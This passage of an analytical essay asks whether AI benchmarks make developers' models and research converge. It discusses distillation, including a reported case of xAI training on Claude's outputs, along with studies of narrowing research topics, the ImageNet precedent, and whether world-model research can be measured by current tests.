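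Even if models are too alike, benchmarks may not be the cause. Developers who compete on tests of contest mathematics and software repair have no direct reason to make their models use the same metaphors, because metaphors don't affect the scores. Arena's voters do judge creative writing, however, so tuning models for their votes could contribute. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear because companies keep their training details secret. They suggest that developers may share sources of data, or that one company's training data may include text written by another's model.

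Developers sometimes deliberately train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. xAI reportedly did this with Claude for months. After Anthropic withdrew xAI's official access in January 2026, xAI's engineers continued through personal accounts and an intermediary service called Blackbox AI, according to The Decoder, which cites The Information. Musk has also admitted in court that xAI "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called this standard practice in the industry. If he is right, distillation could explain much of the similarity between developers' models.

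Shared mistakes can help tell the causes apart. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, training reinforces only answers that a program has marked correct. Two models trained this way for the same test should come to agree on correct answers, but there is no particular reason for them to make the same mistakes. A model trained on a rival's answers also picks up the rival's mistakes. Agreement as close as that between Google's and Writer's models therefore suggests a common origin more than training for the same test. However, models trained for the same test could also share mistakes if their developers bought practice material from the same supplier, including the same faulty answers.

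Researchers could test whether practicing for the same test leads models to make the same errors. They could train copies of several developers' open models on the same practice questions, then check whether the copies miss new questions in the same way more often than the originals do. For comparison, they could train other copies on a single rival's answers. If only the copies trained on the rival's answers began to share errors, practicing for the same test would be a poor explanation of the results from HELM and Hugging Face.

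The xAI case also suggests that two companies could have nearly identical models even if their research had little in common. The Decoder reported that xAI's team for the main phase of training had shrunk to fewer than five people, and that four leaders of its coding work had left within months. A company in that position can make its model behave more like Claude without doing the kind of research that produced Claude.

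### Concentration in published research

Most studies of what AI researchers work on use published papers. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. The study covered 43,140 papers, according to a later summary by Koch (2023). It found that researchers working on the same task, such as recognising faces or translating text, concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets.

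This is good evidence that academic researchers had common targets, but not that they used the same methods. It may also be out of date, because developers now adopt new tests so quickly that a popular one has less time to become a field's permanent focus.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, make a stronger claim about methods, based on interviews and computer analysis. They argue that the field has become an "epistemic monoculture", meaning that it has settled on one way of doing research, which is building ever larger deep neural networks. In Eriksson and colleagues' summary of the argument, several rival approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that rank methods on one number, usually accuracy. Adding data and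 computing power raises a deep network's accuracy fairly reliably, so the ranking rewards that approach. Other methods might be easier to explain or cheaper to run, but the ranking doesn't count those advantages. If researchers can publish in the best places only by beating the record, their "safest research choice" is to improve a method that already works.

The preprint *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* presents AI research as an exception among the sciences. In other sciences, according to the preprint, agreement forms gradually through peer review and citation, and several qualities count at once.

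This historical account is plausible, but researchers may instead have dropped the older methods because deep learning was better at tasks they cared about, with or without a ranking. The timing fits both explanations equally well. Distinguishing between them would require a comparable field that had deep learning but no benchmarks.

### What companies publish and what they keep

Studies of published research suggest that companies work on a narrower range of subjects than universities do. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) analysed preprints, papers that researchers post online before formal review, and found that the variety of topics in AI had stopped growing. Work involving companies was less varied and more influential than purely academic work, and company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

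Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, cites other studies that found industry research concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods. Houssard also analyzed about 9,250 papers with published code and found that purely academic work differed significantly from work involving industry researchers. Mixed teams chose questions closer to industry's, and their papers and code were more successful. This success gives academics a reason, unrelated to benchmarks, to follow companies' interests.

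Broader counts show researchers changing direction together, but not why. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorted AI research into 150 topics, of which 45 were gaining popularity, 71 stable and 34 declining, and suggested that the dominance of deep learning was overshadowing other work. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. It describes a shift from making models bigger and recognising images towards reasoning, safety and agents, though a field can shift like this without becoming less varied. By 2025, reasoning, handling long texts and training on human preferences each accounted for more than 200 papers a year.

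None of these studies measures what the leading developers work on internally, which the companies largely keep secret. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the number of AI preprints written only by industry researchers rose by about 105% between 2023 and 2024 and by another 20% in 2025, but companies choose what to publish. OpenAI did not publish the details of o1's training, and DeepSeek published its own method only in January 2025, so a count of papers at the end of 2024 would have missed the most important thing the two companies had in common.

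Selective publication can also make developers' research look more alike than it is. Two companies may publish on the same fashionable topics because papers help them recruit, while they use most of their computing power for different work. How each developer divides its computing power among lines of research would be much better evidence than its papers. Even a rough breakdown, published a year late, would show whether research directions are converging.

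### The argument over narrowing

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) makes the most thorough recent case against benchmarks. Drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, it argues that benchmarks can narrow research even if nobody intends it. A record score brings citations, downloads and trust, so researchers have good professional reasons to work on a small set of tests. Wealthy institutions write most of the tests that become popular, and so decide what counts as progress. Researchers with other aims have to express their results as benchmark scores or accept that few people will notice their work.

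Branford and Kraft's main example is work on languages with little online text. Most popular benchmarks test English only, and those that cover smaller languages often use translations of English questions. A team that builds a much better system for one such language may therefore have no respected ranking to show it on. They also cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that more than half either used a disputed definition of the ability they were meant to measure or didn't define it at all. If the review is right, researchers may be competing over skills that have no agreed definition.

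One objection is that AI research is expensive, so small laboratories would fall behind even without benchmarks. Branford and Kraft reply that this is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because research looks so expensive only when progress means beating the record on tests that reward scale. That may be true of academic prestige, but it is less convincing for companies, whose customers also pay for stronger models that take a great deal of computing power to train. The paper is a philosophical argument, so it does not estimate how much research on other subjects would have happened otherwise.

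#### What ImageNet did for neural networks

Defenders of benchmarks often point to AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest, which Koch and Peterson treat as the beginning of the problem. At the time, many computer vision researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, but AlexNet won by about ten percentage points. Because all entrants had faced the same test, sceptics couldn't put the result down to easier data or generous marking.

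Researchers quickly changed their minds about deep learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that supporters of neural networks founded their own conference, ICLR, in 2013, and that three of the field's leading figures later named AlexNet as the catalyst of the deep learning revolution. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson says there had been a lot of stigma around deep learning. He thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept it, and perhaps still wouldn't have. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* likewise calls deep learning a triumph for benchmarking.

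ImageNet may have both encouraged and discouraged new ideas. The contest let neural networks, then an unpopular method, defeat the established ones, but once they were on top, the same kind of contest gave researchers little reason to work on anything else. A benchmark's effect on a new idea depends on how well the idea already works. A public test helps a method that can beat the record this year, because the result is hard to dismiss, but a method that needs ten more years of work will keep losing, and its supporters will have to find funders who don't judge by rankings. Neural networks went through such a period before 2012, and ImageNet didn't help them until that period was nearly over.

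Challenging the leaders has also become more expensive. A professor and two students trained AlexNet on two graphics cards. No university could afford to test a new method that showed its worth only when given as much computing power as today's leading models. Low-cost entries can still do well on some benchmarks, such as the ARC-AGI contest that NVIDIA's team won with a small model. But most public rankings order models by performance regardless of cost, so a small team with a clever method would rank low.

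### Bets that benchmarks reward or miss

Developers still try different approaches, and public tests differ greatly in how much they reflect those choices. In Olympiad mathematics, some companies stayed with formal proofs while others moved to ordinary language. Contests that grade whole proofs can reward either approach. AIME scores barely reflect the choice because only the final answer counts, so a developer that had found a much more reliable way to prove theorems could get the same score as one whose model guessed well.

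A second bet, which benchmarks reward generously, is to learn from a rival instead of doing the original research. If xAI's model had matched Claude on a coding test by training on Claude's answers, the ranking would have shown a tie without showing that one company's progress depended on the other's. A company that mainly copies will find it hard to get far ahead of the model it copies, and it also needs continued access to that model. The Decoder reported that xAI was renting out computing power to Anthropic and Google, supposedly as a stopgap, instead of using it to train its own models.

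Other researchers reject the dominant approach. The best known is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the credit for deep learning but has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He favours world models, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next in a scene, without trying to predict every detail. A robot with a good world model could work out that a cup will fall if pushed off a table, and plan accordingly, without putting the problem into words. One participant in the *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* interviews expressed a milder doubt: he or she expected researchers eventually to find designs better than the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

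Public benchmarks would make it easier to show the value of a better replacement for the transformer than of a world model. The replacement could still read and write text, so its developers could test it on AIME or SWE-bench Verified immediately and show that it works better, as AlexNet's did on ImageNet. Eight of the nine most popular benchmarks of 2025 consist entirely or almost entirely of text, and the other, MMMU, consists of college-level questions about still images. A world model that had learned how objects move but couldn't write an essay or a program would score close to zero on all nine.

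ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing world models, but its worlds are flat grids, and the leading language models already do well on it by describing the games in code. Researchers who favor world models will probably need their own tests, such as robot tasks or predictions from video, and will then have to persuade rival chatbot developers to use them.
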